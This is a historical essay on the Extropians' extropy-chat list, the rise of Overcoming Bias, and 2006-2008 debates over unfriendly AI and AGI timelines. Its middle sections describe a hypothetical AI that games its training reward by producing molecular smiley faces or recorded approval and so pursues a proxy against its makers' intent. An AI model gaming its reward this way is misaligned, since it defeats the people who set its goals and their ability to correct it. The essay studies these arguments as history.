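# The extropy-chat mailing list in 2007 and 2008, and the move of AI debate to Overcoming Bias

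## The extropy-chat list and the start of Overcoming Bias

Extropy-chat is the email list of the Extropians, a group of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits. The group formed in California in the late 1980s, and in the 1990s its members began arguing by email about the future of machine intelligence. Members included the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer and cryptographer Hal Finney, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. In November 2006 Hanson opened Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human judgment. Over the next two years the blog became the main place for debate about AI, though the list kept running.

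### The Extropians and their list

Max More, a philosopher, and Tom Bell founded the Extropy Institute in 1990. The word "extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy. The Extropy Institute's *Support our future* defines it broadly as the intelligence, order and vitality of a living thing or an organization, together with its capacity and drive to improve. More (1996) posted *The Extropian Principles* to the list to tell newer subscribers what held the group together. It has five headings: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The section on spontaneous order is largely a case for free markets. More was cheerful about machines, and expected people to evolve alongside the products of their minds and finally merge with them. He favored careful development of powerful technologies, but *The Extropian Principles* does not discuss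 machines with goals of their own that are bad for people.

More had already used two terms from the later arguments, "uploading" and "Singularity". By "uploading" he meant moving a personality out of a biological body and into something better. An upload, more exactly, is a person's mind run on a computer by copying how the brain works, which is also called whole brain emulation. More described the Singularity as a time of change so fast and radical that nobody today can foresee life beyond it, and he said that only some Extropians expected one. In the word's usual sense, the change is caused by intelligence greater than human. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine able to do the full range of human mental work. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for AI designed to have goals that are good for people, and unfriendly AI is AI whose goals are not.

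Finney joined the list in August 1991, which he thought was at or near its beginning (Finney, 1996, *Re: The Extropian Principles*). The list was then private, open only to members of the Institute and other paying subscribers, most of whom already knew each other. It later moved to new software and a new host and dropped its fee, and strangers began to join. Greg Burch (1998), in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures*, dated this change to a little over three years before he wrote.

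A subscriber sent a message to one address, and the software mailed a copy to everyone on the list. Mike C. (1997), in *Meta: Remember The Faqs*, explained that the software also altered the headers so that replies went to the whole list by default. To reply privately, a subscriber had to type in the other person's address. The public default made it easy to argue and to quarrel in front of everyone. Mike C. asked people to quote only a line or two, to keep "me-too" messages off the list, and not to debate the basics; someone who argued for a natural death at sixty, for example, could expect to be refuted and then ignored.

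A year later More lifted the ban on basics. He set up a second list for Institute members only and opened the main one to everyone, including opponents (More 1998, *META: Extropians list to become two lists*). Burch's rules let the Institute expel people who traded insults, after a complaint and a possible appeal, but nobody vetted messages before they went out. In November 2000 Russell still called the Institute's lists "free and unmoderated", while explaining that recent personal attacks had led the Institute to ask new subscribers for a phone number and a home address (Russell 2000, *Re: Extropians Mailing List*).

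In September 1998, Hanson wanted subscribers to examine one claim about AI, the novelist Vernor Vinge's forecast of very fast progress once superhuman intelligence exists. Finney thought that within a few decades computers would supply most of the world's total thinking power. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, he saw no reason why problem-solving ability should not grow thousands or millions of times over. Hanson answered that even if total computing power was what mattered, at current rates it would double in maybe two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Yudkowsky had in mind a few big wins in AI design, but Hanson argued that the record of AI research pointed to many small insights that take years to accumulate.

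The two men would have recognizably the same disagreement on the blog ten years later. In 1998, the form of the discussion bothered Hanson. People kept using their own meanings of "singularity", the discussion broke up into a list of possibilities, and no single view got enough criticism for anyone to make progress on it. By 16 September he had given up the attempt.

Other people gave up on the list itself. In *Re: META: List Focus*, from October 2001, a member wrote that he had stopped getting the list by email at least a year earlier because he was deleting most of the messages. Friends he sent there quickly unsubscribed. He wanted something more like Slashdot, a technology news site whose readers marked comments up or down. Complaints that noise was crowding out good argument are therefore at least five years older than Overcoming Bias, and anyone who argues that the blog spoiled a healthy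 list has to account for them.

After technical trouble with the old list in 2003, its people rebuilt it on a new platform and renamed it extropy-chat. Posters from the old list were writing there within the first month. In Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, Giulio Prisco, a member since the 1990s, treats the two as one list that changed its name. Subject lines carried the tag "[extropy-chat]" at first and "[ExI]" by 2007.

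### The Institute closes

On 3 May 2006 Natasha Vita-More, the Extropy Institute's president, wrote to the list that the board had voted unanimously to close the Institute. *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future* (Vita-More, 2006) explains that the Institute considered its mission "essentially completed". It had set out to develop a philosophy of transhumanism, encourage debate and bring the ideas to the public. Vita-More listed what it had done toward these goals, including a journal, five conferences, the two email lists and a 2004 summit on the conservative backlash against new technology. The website would become a reference library, and the board would next promote the Proactionary Principle, which Vita-More presented as a bridge between conservative and progress-oriented views of technology.

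Organizations tend to describe their own closure this way, but there was also a financial reason. A former board member, writing in Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report*, mentions "little financial support" when discussing the decision. Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* (2006) called the announcement "post-hoc", which suggests that at least one sympathetic observer thought the real change had come earlier.

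Vita-More listed the email lists among the Institute's achievements and announced no plan to shut them. Extropy-chat continued, and in 2014 Prisco called it one of the oldest mailing lists still active. But it had lost the Institute, which Burch's rules had made the list's "owner", with the sole right to expel people. The Institute had also supplied the journal and the conferences that gave members other reasons to belong. When Hanson launched his blog six months later, no similar organization supported the list.

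### Overcoming Bias

The organization behind the blog was the Future of Humanity Institute, a small research group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilization. Hanson writes in his short biography that he began blogging in November 2006, about the time he became a research associate there, and that the tenure he had won the year before made this possible. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, counts the blog as part of the institute's outreach. He also recalls that one of the institute's early interests was how to think well about very uncertain things, and that AI safety became a major focus only after 2010.

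Hanson began his opening post on Overcoming Bias, dated 20 November 2006, by asking how we can better believe what is true. He wrote that our minds lean toward overconfidence and wishful thinking, and also lead us to think we have already corrected for these tendencies. He proposed spending a bit less effort on each particular topic and a bit more on the general problem of being less biased. Other topics were welcome if they illustrated an important bias.

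A notice from that week, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), named five of the contributors: Hanson, Bostrom, Finney, Peter McCluskey and Yudkowsky. Most of them came from the Extropians' list. Hanson, Finney and Yudkowsky had argued with one another there in 1998. Bostrom appears among the prominent Extropians in *A double feature on the Extropians*, a later writer's sketch of the group, and his ideas about uploads came up in the same 1998 discussion. McCluskey, an investor, shared Hanson's interest in prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, but his part in the list is much less clear.

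The circle was wider than these five. Midas Oracle's *Overcoming Bias dot com* reported 14 authors at the launch, and an early snapshot of the site in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* has 21, among them academic economists and philosophers as well as Anders Sandberg and Lee Corbin. But a long list of contributors says little about who wrote. LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* gives every post from 20 November to 14 December 2006 with its author, and the count comes out like this:

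| Author | Posts |
|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | 24 |
| Hal Finney | 9 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 5 |
| Peter McCluskey | 3 |
| Nick Bostrom | 2 |
| Four others together | 5 |

The same five people wrote 43 of the first 48 posts. None of the 48 titles mentions artificial intelligence. The subjects include prediction markets, overconfidence, the politics of academics, friendly suburbs, and the placebo effect. These writers did not join the blog to find a better place to argue about AI.

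### Arguing by email and arguing on a blog

Any subscriber could start a topic on extropy-chat, but only approved authors could do so on Overcoming Bias. Prospective authors had to send Hanson a link to a thoughtful essay on the subject, and he moderated the posts. Everybody else could comment if they were polite, stayed on topic and did not write at great length. Midas Oracle quoted Hanson as preferring the word "forum" to "blog", because a blog suggested people writing for an audience, and he pictured the authors mainly talking to each other while others listened or joined in. In that respect the new site was closer to the private Extropians list of the early 1990s than to the open list that followed, although, unlike the private list, anybody could read it.

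Replies also worked differently on the list and the blog. An email reply goes to the same mailboxes as the original message, with the same prominence, and its writer can change the subject line and take the discussion elsewhere. Three people with three definitions of "singularity" can each steer the thread toward their own, as happened to Hanson in 1998. A blog comment stays beneath the post, which sets the question, and a critic who wants equal prominence has to become an author. This keeps an argument on one claim for longer, but it also gives considerable power to whoever writes the posts, and an outsider with a strong objection was better placed on the list.

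Overcoming Bias later tightened these rules further. Its *About* page asked people to keep comments under 500 words and generally to write no more than two of the ten most recent comments. Longer comments belonged in a monthly open thread. These limits would have made it hard to answer a message point by point, as some people on extropy-chat liked to do.

Posts on Overcoming Bias could also reach people who had not chosen to receive all of a mailing list's traffic, because anyone with a link could read them and readers shared the links. In *Misc Meta*, from late 2007, Yudkowsky noted that one of his political posts had reached first place on Reddit, a site where users vote on links, after a reader submitted it under a headline the reader had written. The economist Tyler Cowen (2007), in *Expert Sitings*, recommended the blog to readers of *Foreign Policy*. Few of those people would have subscribed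 to a transhumanist mailing list.

Yudkowsky made the most use of the format. By his own account, he posted daily from August 2007 through May 2009 because he suspected that a daily deadline would make him write faster, and he judged the experiment "a smashing success". In November 2007 he wrote 40,965 words of posts, almost 1,400 a day, not counting comments. He put the traffic at about 250,000 pageviews a month. That figure covers the whole blog, which was mostly about human rationality, so it doesn't measure the audience for writing about AI.

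He also said that the posts depended heavily on one another and were best read in order, and he offered a graph of those dependencies. A mailing-list writer who wants to build on an earlier argument has to restate it or hope that people remember it. Yudkowsky could link to the earlier post, and newcomers could go back and catch up. One blogger, nameandnature (2008), had been working through the archives that October and was leaving comments that referred to old posts.

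Peter McCluskey, one of the blog's founders, planned to post between once a month and once a week (McCluskey 2006, *New blog*). A year later, he was not among the contributors Yudkowsky named as having ten or more posts, who were Hanson, Finney, Bostrom, Yudkowsky himself and four newer contributors.

### The archive

List messages also have web addresses, so the blog's advantage here was one of degree. Little from the list's earliest years is publicly available. Finney, quoted by Prisco, blamed an early policy of "quasi-secrecy" about archives for the loss of much of the discussion he remembered as the liveliest. The archives were public from 1996, as Astralos (2002) explained in *Re: forum.javien.com ?* to a subscriber who had found his own posts by searching for his name. McFadzean (2002) opened a web board, announced in *ANNOUNCE: ExI BBS*, that held the messages from July 1996 on and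 passed new ones to and from the list. However, according to a comment on *AI Risk & Opportunity*, one main copy of the old archive blocked search engines, so the commenter put up a mirror. The official extropy-chat archive begins in October 2003.

In 2026 an enthusiast built a web explorer for the older archive, which has about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. He added the newer archive after a veteran of the list pointed it out, and the explorer now holds about 256,000 messages over 20 years. Users can follow a thread, see all of one author's messages, or browse a map that places messages on similar subjects near each other. The topic tags are only a rough guide because they come from keywords alone.

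By subtraction, extropy-chat carried about 126,000 messages, roughly as many as the old list carried in less than half the time. If both archives are close to complete, yearly traffic fell a lot after 2003. The totals don't show when the decline began, and they are equally consistent with a start before the blog existed and a start in 2007. The messages discussed below are examples from the archive and don't measure its traffic.

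## The 2007 argument over whether unfriendly AI is a real danger

In May 2007, six months after Overcoming Bias opened, people on extropy-chat were arguing about whether unfriendly AI was a danger at all. The thread, titled "Unfrendly [sic] AI is a mistaken idea", ran into June. On 24 May a subscriber, Brent Allsop, asked people in the different camps to turn their old posts into a concise statement of their view, so that others wouldn't have to read the group's whole history. List members had been arguing about AI for well over a decade but seem to have had no agreed place to send newcomers.

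### Wallace's case

Russell Wallace (2007) answered Allsop the same day in *Unfrendly AI is a mistaken idea*. He thought the whole question of Friendly or unfriendly AI came from anthropomorphism. Humans had been the only general intelligences for a million years, so people pictured AGI as metal men with human psychology. He thought experts made the same mistake when they talked about "human-level AGI", because the phrase implied a self-willed mind that acts without direction, or even against it, and whose motives people have to trust.

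The same idea was still appearing on the list in November 2025, when Keith Henson's post *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) forwarded an essay by Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology. Drexler starts by observing that every intelligence we have known came from biological evolution, and that this has shaped our intuitions about what intelligence is.

Wallace's main example was the F-22 fighter jet, and he asked whether it has bird-level flight. It flies far faster than any bird, but unlike a bird, it needs people to manufacture, refuel and maintain it. He granted that advanced nanotechnology might someday give a jet these missing abilities and that no known law of physics forbids it, but he argued that engineers would have no practical reason to burden a combat aircraft with them. If anyone ever built a plane with all the abilities of a bird, he thought it would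 be hobbyists, "for the coolness factor", long after it had stopped mattering.

He argued that intelligence likewise has a complex shape and can't be placed on a single scale. By his estimate, computers were already a quadrillion times better than people at arithmetic and infinitely worse at almost everything else. He thought an AGI would not need to copy every human ability, just as an F-22 does not need to lay eggs.

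Wallace then took up the idea of an AI, AGI0, that designs its own successor, AGI1. He wrote that AGI0 would have no motive for creating AGI1 and no reason to prefer one string of bits over another as the design. His reason was that there is no function *intelligence(program)* that takes any program and returns a number for how intelligent it is. He held that there is instead a family of functions *intelligence(program, job)*, which return a number for how well a program does a given job, although in general no computer can calculate that number. Jobs come from the real world, he argued, and people run the real world. He thought this alone would keep people in the loop, even if all the technical problems were solved.

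Wallace concluded from this that developers should stop thinking of AGI as a human child and start treating it as an extension of the human mind. He thought asking whether it would be Friendly made about as much sense as asking whether it would have a beard. In his view, developers would have to understand AGI to keep improving it, so they could use "black box" methods, whose workings nobody can follow, only in isolated modules. Each step in its development would have to make it more useful to people.

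### Where the argument holds and where it fails

Wallace was right that a single "human level" is a poor measure for machines that are far ahead of people at some tasks and hopeless at others. Members of the old list had often argued with one scale in mind. When a member said that his robot was his because he had bought it, Eugene Leitl (2000), in *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, asked how anyone could own something significantly smarter than himself. Wallace could fairly have objected that Leitl didn't specify which tasks the robot would be smarter at.

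But he also needed to show that a machine without the full range of human abilities is safe, and his own example counts against that. An F-22 can't refuel or repair itself, but it is extremely dangerous. To do a particular kind of harm, an AI would need only the relevant abilities, such as finding software flaws or persuading people, and it could be worse than a child at everything else. It could depend on people for electricity and spare parts and still hurt them, as long as somebody kept supplying it.

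The comparison with vehicles also overlooks that an AI might help design its successor, which a vehicle can't do. This had come up on the old list in October 2000. Damien Broderick suggested that mainstream AI researchers would find work on Friendly AI premature, as if horse-and-buggy designers were securing a windshield against the sound barrier, though he said this wasn't his own view. Yudkowsky (2000), in *`friendly AI' research*, was reminded of an old objection to fears about escaping nanomachines, which compared them to a runaway car that feeds itself on tree sap. He wrote, "The day they build a self-improving horse and buggy...", without finishing the sentence.

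Wallace answered that AGI0 would have no motive. But if the job is "write a better AI program", then *intelligence(program, job)* measures the ability that worried Yudkowsky, and AGI0 needs no motive of its own because its owner has given it the job. Many people would want that job done. They would be in the loop when they assigned it, but nothing in the argument shows that they would stay in it for the thousand steps that follow.

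He could fall back on the economic claim that professional engineers have no use for a machine that runs without people. I doubt many investors would have bet on that, because people are slow and expensive, and companies often pay engineers to remove them from a process. Wallace's expectation about black boxes has already proved wrong. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are very large neural networks, and their developers have kept improving them while understanding only a little of what goes on inside.

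### Emotion and motive

By 8 June the thread had turned to whether an intelligent machine would need emotions. Stathis Papaioannou (2007), in *Unfrendly AI is a mistaken idea*, wrote that John K Clark, another subscriber, had pointed out that emotion evolved before intelligence. Lee Corbin, whom Papaioannou quotes, wrote that he used to agree with Clark because emotion sometimes plays an important part in what looks like purely intellectual work, at least in humans. Clark therefore seems to have held that intelligence and emotion go together. If that were true of machines, Wallace could not dismiss their motives as something people had imagined.

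Corbin (2001), in *Keeping AI at bay*, had already answered a member who joked that an evolved AI might resent its makers. He called this a very common error and said that such emotions don't simply happen in an AI. A set of card experiments from the laboratory of the neurologist Antonio Damasio later drew him toward Clark's view. Papaioannou posted a long excerpt from the paper, which Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues published in *Science* in 1997.

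The players had $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards. Every card from decks A and B paid $100, and every card from C and D paid $50. Some cards also carried a penalty, large in A and B and small in C and D, so that A and B lost money overall and C and D made money. The players couldn't predict the penalties, and they didn't know that the game would stop after 100 cards. Ten healthy people took part, along with six patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, on both sides of the brain. The experimenters recorded each choice and measured skin conductance, which rises when a person is aroused and sweats. After 20 cards, and then after every ten, they also asked the players what they thought was going on.

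Healthy players began to show a skin response before choosing from the bad decks at about card 10. At card 20 none of them could explain the game. By about card 50 all of them had a hunch that decks A and B were riskier, and by card 80 many could say why. Seven of the ten reached a correct explanation, but the other three also chose well. None of the patients showed the anticipatory response. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but still chose badly.

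Papaioannou added that other researchers had repeated the experiment and concluded that the players who chose well did consciously know which decks were good. This weakens the claim that feeling came before knowledge in the healthy players. It is weaker evidence against the finding that the patients had the knowledge but didn't act on it, though that finding is based on three people.

He accepted that humans need emotion, since without it they would have no reason to act or to choose one action over another. But he denied that this was a guide to building an AI. No programmer would solve the card game by first inventing a computer equivalent of emotional learning, he wrote, except perhaps as an academic exercise. A program could average what each deck had paid and pick the deck with the highest average.

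A poster with the display name "A B", who signed himself Jeffrey Herrlich (2007), objected to the evolutionary premise in *Unfrendly AI is a mistaken idea*, arguing that intelligence came before emotion. An insect has some intelligence, he wrote, and the visual cortex has to process a scene intelligently before a person can see a loved one and feel anything about it. He counted any useful processing of information as intelligence. If Clark meant something closer to human reasoning, both could be right about evolution, and Papaioannou's point about programmers would hold either way.

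The word "emotion" caused similar trouble. Almost nine years earlier, a member of the old list had written in *AI's and Emotions* that decisions don't require arousal, but that assigning value is the basis of emotion. By that definition, even the program that averages the decks has the basis of emotion, because it ranks outcomes. An AI can rank outcomes in a way that is bad for people whether or not it feels anything.

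### The case Yudkowsky sent the list in 2006

Yudkowsky had put an argument of this kind to the list a year earlier. On 4 June 2006, he announced drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom was editing, in *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky 2006). He recommended starting with the chapter on errors of human judgment. He meant the other to be the new standard introduction to Friendly AI. He sent the announcement to eight addresses, including extropy-chat.

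The AI chapter used a proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, as an example of failure. In a 2001 journal article, Hibbard had suggested first building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Developers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex ones as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded the new machines and unhappiness punished them. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces if it became a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person.

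Yudkowsky compared the problem to a story about the US Army, which he later told at greater length on the blog. In that version, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photos of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photos without a mistake, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source and said the story might not be true, so it is an illustration of the problem, not evidence for it.

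Hibbard (2006) replied the next day in *Two draft papers* that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network. He argued that a superintelligence would recognize human expressions better than people do and would certainly not be fooled by tiny smiley faces. He also said he had changed his proposal in 2004 so that the machine would keep relearning what happiness is, with human agreement as the reward.

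Yudkowsky answered that the problem applied to all supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labeled by people. He said Hibbard imagined the AI looking over its code and noticing a mistake, but "The AI *is* the code". While the machine is weak, he argued, it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody gets the chance to teach it that they don't count. Once it is a superintelligence, it can make so many that they outweigh its makers' frowns.

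He also explained why he had singled out Hibbard. The book's editors wanted him to quote specific people. Most of the views he opposed existed only in conversation or on email lists, where nobody expects a message written in half an hour to meet journal standards, but Hibbard had published his.

In his next message Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he thought reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, must fail to produce intelligence, or would produce intelligence but fail at friendliness. He also set conditions for a fair example. The machine should recognize emotions as well as any human, understand what makes each person happy in the long term, and understand how people affect one another. It should count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it has no reason to kill unhappy people. It should average happiness, so that it gains nothing by changing the number of people,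 and give more weight to unhappiness. Yudkowsky called this "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic".

His reply of 12 June contains the clearest form of his argument. Any AI can tell a smiley from a human smile, because the two images differ. Whether it puts them in the same category is a separate matter, and the training examples may not settle it. A simplified version of his example looks like this:

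| What the AI sees | Label in training | If it learned "human smile" | If it learned "smile shape" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human smile | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dog, cat, boat or car | No | No | No |
| Molecular smiley | Never shown | No | Yes |

Both rules fit all the training examples, and more computing power doesn't help the machine choose between them. Retraining it on human agreement has the same problem, because the machine could fill the galaxy with tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!"

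Hibbard replied that people constantly rely on a shared sense of what words mean, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as they do if it was rewarded for agreeing with them. Since people almost unanimously agree that a smiley is not a human, he thought it inconsistent to assume that a machine could be clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to see this. Hibbard (2006) summarized the dispute in *Reply to AIRisk* and attributed it to a "preference for drama over reason".

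The charge of inconsistency fails because a machine can know what people mean by "smile" and still have a different category built into its rewards. Large language models have since learned to sort such cases much as people do. This supports Hibbard's view about recognition but doesn't settle what a machine will pursue. But Yudkowsky overstated his case when he told Hibbard that the proposal would destroy the world. His example shows only that the training data don't rule this out. He also didn't give the general demonstration Hibbard had asked for, that reinforcement learning must end badly.

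On SL4, Robin Lee Powell raised a different objection, that the machine would simply switch on everybody's pleasure centers. Hibbard said that most people would not recognize this as long-term life satisfaction, which involves things like love and meaningful work, and that the machine would share that judgment. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, whereas the machine would care only about making them happy. Hibbard's replies kept assuming that the machine would understand happiness as people do and act on that understanding, which was the point in dispute.

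Hibbard also thought AI could be harmful. In *SIAI critique*, an earlier response to guidelines from Yudkowsky's employer, the Singularity Institute, he wanted regulation of the wealthy organizations that would own the most powerful AIs. He also complained that the guidelines did not rigorously define words such as "good", a complaint similar to the one Yudkowsky later made about Hibbard's use of "happiness".

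This exchange went to extropy-chat and several other lists, but delivery to extropy-chat was not very reliable. Hibbard added to his message of 7 June that his recent posts there had all bounced, and he asked somebody to forward the message.

### The two arguments side by side

Wallace, Papaioannou and Herrlich neither quote nor answer Yudkowsky in their 2007 messages. Yudkowsky may have posted elsewhere in the thread, but Wallace's statement reads as though he had never seen the case from the previous June. The machine in that case does a job that people gave it, and has no human psychology or will to rebel. In Wallace's notation, the developers intended the job of making people happy, but their training gave the program the job of producing whatever it classes as a smile. While the program is weak, both jobs lead to the same behavior, and a person in the loop sees nothing wrong.

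Wallace could still reasonably object that a machine that fills the galaxy with anything must have a huge range of abilities and work without human help, and he didn't believe engineers would build one. Yudkowsky expected such a machine to come from an AI improving itself, the subject of the foom debate on the blog in late 2008. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, his summary from that debate, he described unfriendly AI as the default result.

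Yudkowsky returned to Hibbard in *Magical Categories*, posted on Overcoming Bias on 24 August 2008, and added a calculation to the argument about smileys. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images. A concept sorts every image into "yes" or "no", which makes $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ possible concepts, and any realistic set of training photos is consistent with an enormous number of them. Which of these the AI learns depends on its built-in way of generalizing, and it may not be the one the user had in mind.

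Yudkowsky also accused Hibbard of anthropomorphism, the same fault Wallace had found in believers in unfriendly AI. He wrote that Hibbard found it obvious that a smiley isn't a smile because Hibbard was consulting his own wishes about what the AI should do, and that Hibbard expected a superintelligence to find it obvious too. At the end of the post, Yudkowsky linked to the emails of June 2006 and told readers they had already got the important parts.

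## Forecasts of AGI, uploads and the singularity on the list

The AI debate was growing on Overcoming Bias in 2008, the year for which an old post on the Extropians list had forecast the singularity. In January 2001 Yudkowsky had written that he had changed his mind about several things, including the date of the singularity, which had "moved from 2025 to 2008". Jim Fehlinger (2001), in *What's in store for 2008?*, welcomed the news and then doubted it. He remembered an even earlier forecast of 2035, when he would be 83, and the new date fell before he would have paid off his mortgage.

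### The estimate for 2008

Fehlinger tried to work out how a singularity could arise from the computers he expected in 2008 anyway, which were desktops with 10-gigahertz processors, gigabytes of memory and hundreds of gigabytes of disk space. He thought that even all the computers on the planet working together would be too crude to compare with living intelligence. A singularity would therefore need either a software breakthrough on similar machines or a new kind of hardware, such as molecular or quantum computing. He guessed that Yudkowsky was counting on software, but he himself hoped for new hardware.

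Yudkowsky replied within hours. His estimate still ranged up to 2020, so he thought Fehlinger shouldn't rely on escaping the mortgage, but 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity". He had once imagined the whole human race linking its computers to build the first self-improving AI, but now he thought he had worked out how to build it himself on a Beowulf network, a group of ordinary computers wired together to act as one. Nanotechnology had also advanced much faster than he expected, as had cognitive science and commercial AI to a lesser extent.

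He had also changed his view of the brain. He argued that it needs enormous parallel computing power mainly because its parts are slow, running at about 200 cycles a second. A spreadsheet would need enormous parallel power too on a processor that slow. A fast machine could do the same steps one after another, so he cut his estimate of the power needed for human-equivalent intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. In a later message he gave his old estimate as $10^{17}$ operations a second, in 2025, which makes the new one $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a saving of that size is worth 15 to 20 years:

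$$1.5 \times \log_2 1{,}000 \approx 15 \qquad 1.5 \times \log_2 10{,}000 \approx 20$$

Subtracting 15 to 20 years from 2025 gives 2005 to 2010. Yudkowsky didn't set out this calculation, but his new view of the brain could by itself have moved the date to 2008.

He also said he had started asking instead how soon he would need to do something to get it done before the singularity. Anyone who plans this way wants an early date, because being late is worse than being early. So 2008 was partly a deadline, and 2020, the end of his range, is a fairer test of what he believed.

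Samantha Atkins, a software engineer, asked where she could find the project plans, the staff and the funding. She called the theory about the brain interesting and wanted a write-up, evidence and preferably some peer review. Yudkowsky answered that he had said he thought he knew how to build the AI, not that he had written it down. He said the Singularity Institute would first get tax-exempt status. Then the design had to become detailed enough for engineers to start on, and the Institute had to find money and engineers. On peer review, he said he wasn't making a career out of the argument and had to pick the best argument available and guess from it.

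Chris Hibbert (not the Bill Hibbard of the 2006 dispute) thought Samantha Atkins was being too critical, because Yudkowsky had been asked for the reasons behind a personal projection and had given them without offering to convince anyone. Hibbert still found some of the reasoning "speculative and optimistic at best". Atkins replied that a project meant to deliver so much "in a mere 7 years" had to share more of its plans if people were to count on it. The next day she told Yudkowsky that as many competent people as possible should examine these arguments, because he was betting his strategy on them.

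She had the stronger argument in this exchange. None of Yudkowsky's steps has a date, and his list ends when the engineers start work, so nobody could derive 2008 or any other year from it.

Yudkowsky's dates changed over time. *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described a "hoped-for timeline" in which nothing much happens until the Singularity Institute tests an AI in July 2007. In January 2002 a member asked whether he had once predicted 2006. Yudkowsky didn't recall it, and gave his current range as 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. The member had searched the archives and concluded that his 2001 range was 2008 to 2025, five years longer than the one Yudkowsky gave Fehlinger.

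### Hardware and software

Brian Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, was sure that computing power would not delay a singularity in 2008. He told Fehlinger that Fehlinger's figures were a little too conservative, and forecast chips of about 20 gigahertz, cheap two-terabyte disks and average home connections of at least 100 megabits a second. He also expected some kind of molecular electronics, "almost for sure by 2008". Ordinary desktop processors ran at about 3 gigahertz that year. Faster ones got too hot, so manufacturers were putting several processors on each chip instead. Molecular electronics were not yet on sale. Fehlinger was about right on memory and disks, but he too had expected much higher clock speeds.

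A poster called "nde_plume" looked at cost instead. With enough money, anyone could wire together enough machines to match a brain, so the important date was when a computer's work became cheaper than an engineer's. The comparison came out like this:

| | Human engineer | Pentium computer board |
|---|---|---|
| Useful operations per second | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 10⁹ |
| Cost | $80,000 a year | $500 for three years |
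| Operations per dollar | About 10¹⁴ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |

The poster started from the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of $10^{14}$ operations a second for the whole brain and divided it by 400. A factor of 100 came from assuming that an engineer works about 20% of the time, spends perhaps half of that on engineering, and uses maybe 10% of the brain for conscious thinking. The remaining factor of 4 came from halving the figure twice, because people think about one thing at a time and because their brains evolved for "picking berries, and spearing rabbits". By this reckoning, the computer was already cheaper than the engineer in January 2001. But without the 10% figure and the two halvings, which are guesses, the engineer would be about 20 times cheaper than the computer.

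The poster didn't turn the calculation into a date, arguing that software was so far behind hardware, with so many unsolved problems, that guessing when an AI could replace an engineer was "a crap shoot". This is also a good objection to Brian Atkins's forecast. Cheap hardware makes AGI affordable once somebody knows how to write it, but we can't predict from hardware prices when that will be.

In the same message, the poster also questioned how fast a singularity would be. In the usual story, AI designers double the speed of computers in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on, so that speed grows without limit as the four-year mark approaches. The poster objected that each doubling takes more than design. Once a new design takes less than a day, the time needed to refit the factory matters much more, and refitting still takes people and capital. An AI with molecular nanotechnology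 could do without both, which the poster found "a little frightening".

### Dates in 2007 and 2008

A partial search of the extropy-chat archive found little evidence from the years of the blog. It found no message from 2008 that forecasts AGI or discusses uploads, though there may well be some. Among the 2007 messages, the closest thing to a predicted date for AGI is Wallace's "never". He allowed that somebody might build an AGI shaped like a human mind "in a thousand or a million years or whatever", but not to solve a practical problem.

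Transhumanists were giving much earlier dates at conferences. According to *transvision thursday keynote 26* (2007), notes from the World Transhumanist Association's annual meeting that July, supercomputers might be able to simulate a human brain between 2010 and 2015. The notes rely mainly on exponential trends in processors, brain scanning and DNA sequencing, but include the caveat that software has to advance too. They also describe AGI researchers' estimates as moving closer to 2029, the date given by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known forecaster of the singularity.

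The Singularity Institute held its second Singularity Summit in San Francisco that September, with about 600 people. Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* that Kurzweil expected AI before 2030 and, within 15 years, a $1,000 laptop powerful enough to simulate a brain. Peter Voss, founder of the company Adaptive A.I., thought AI was almost certain within ten years and quite likely within five.

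Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, cast doubt on such claims by recalling failed forecasts. In a 1986 novel by Arthur C. Clarke, set 1,500 years in the future, people can save only a few billion pages of text, and one user at a time waits tens of seconds for an answer. Twenty years after the novel was published, Google stored tens of billions of pages and answered tens of thousands of users in tenths of a second. This is an odd example for a skeptic, because Clarke had underestimated progress. Yudkowsky's hope for July 2007, which had passed two months earlier, would have been a better one. Norvig also noted that world economic output and life expectancy had grown steadily, without speeding up. Kurzweil replied that his claims were mostly about information technology.

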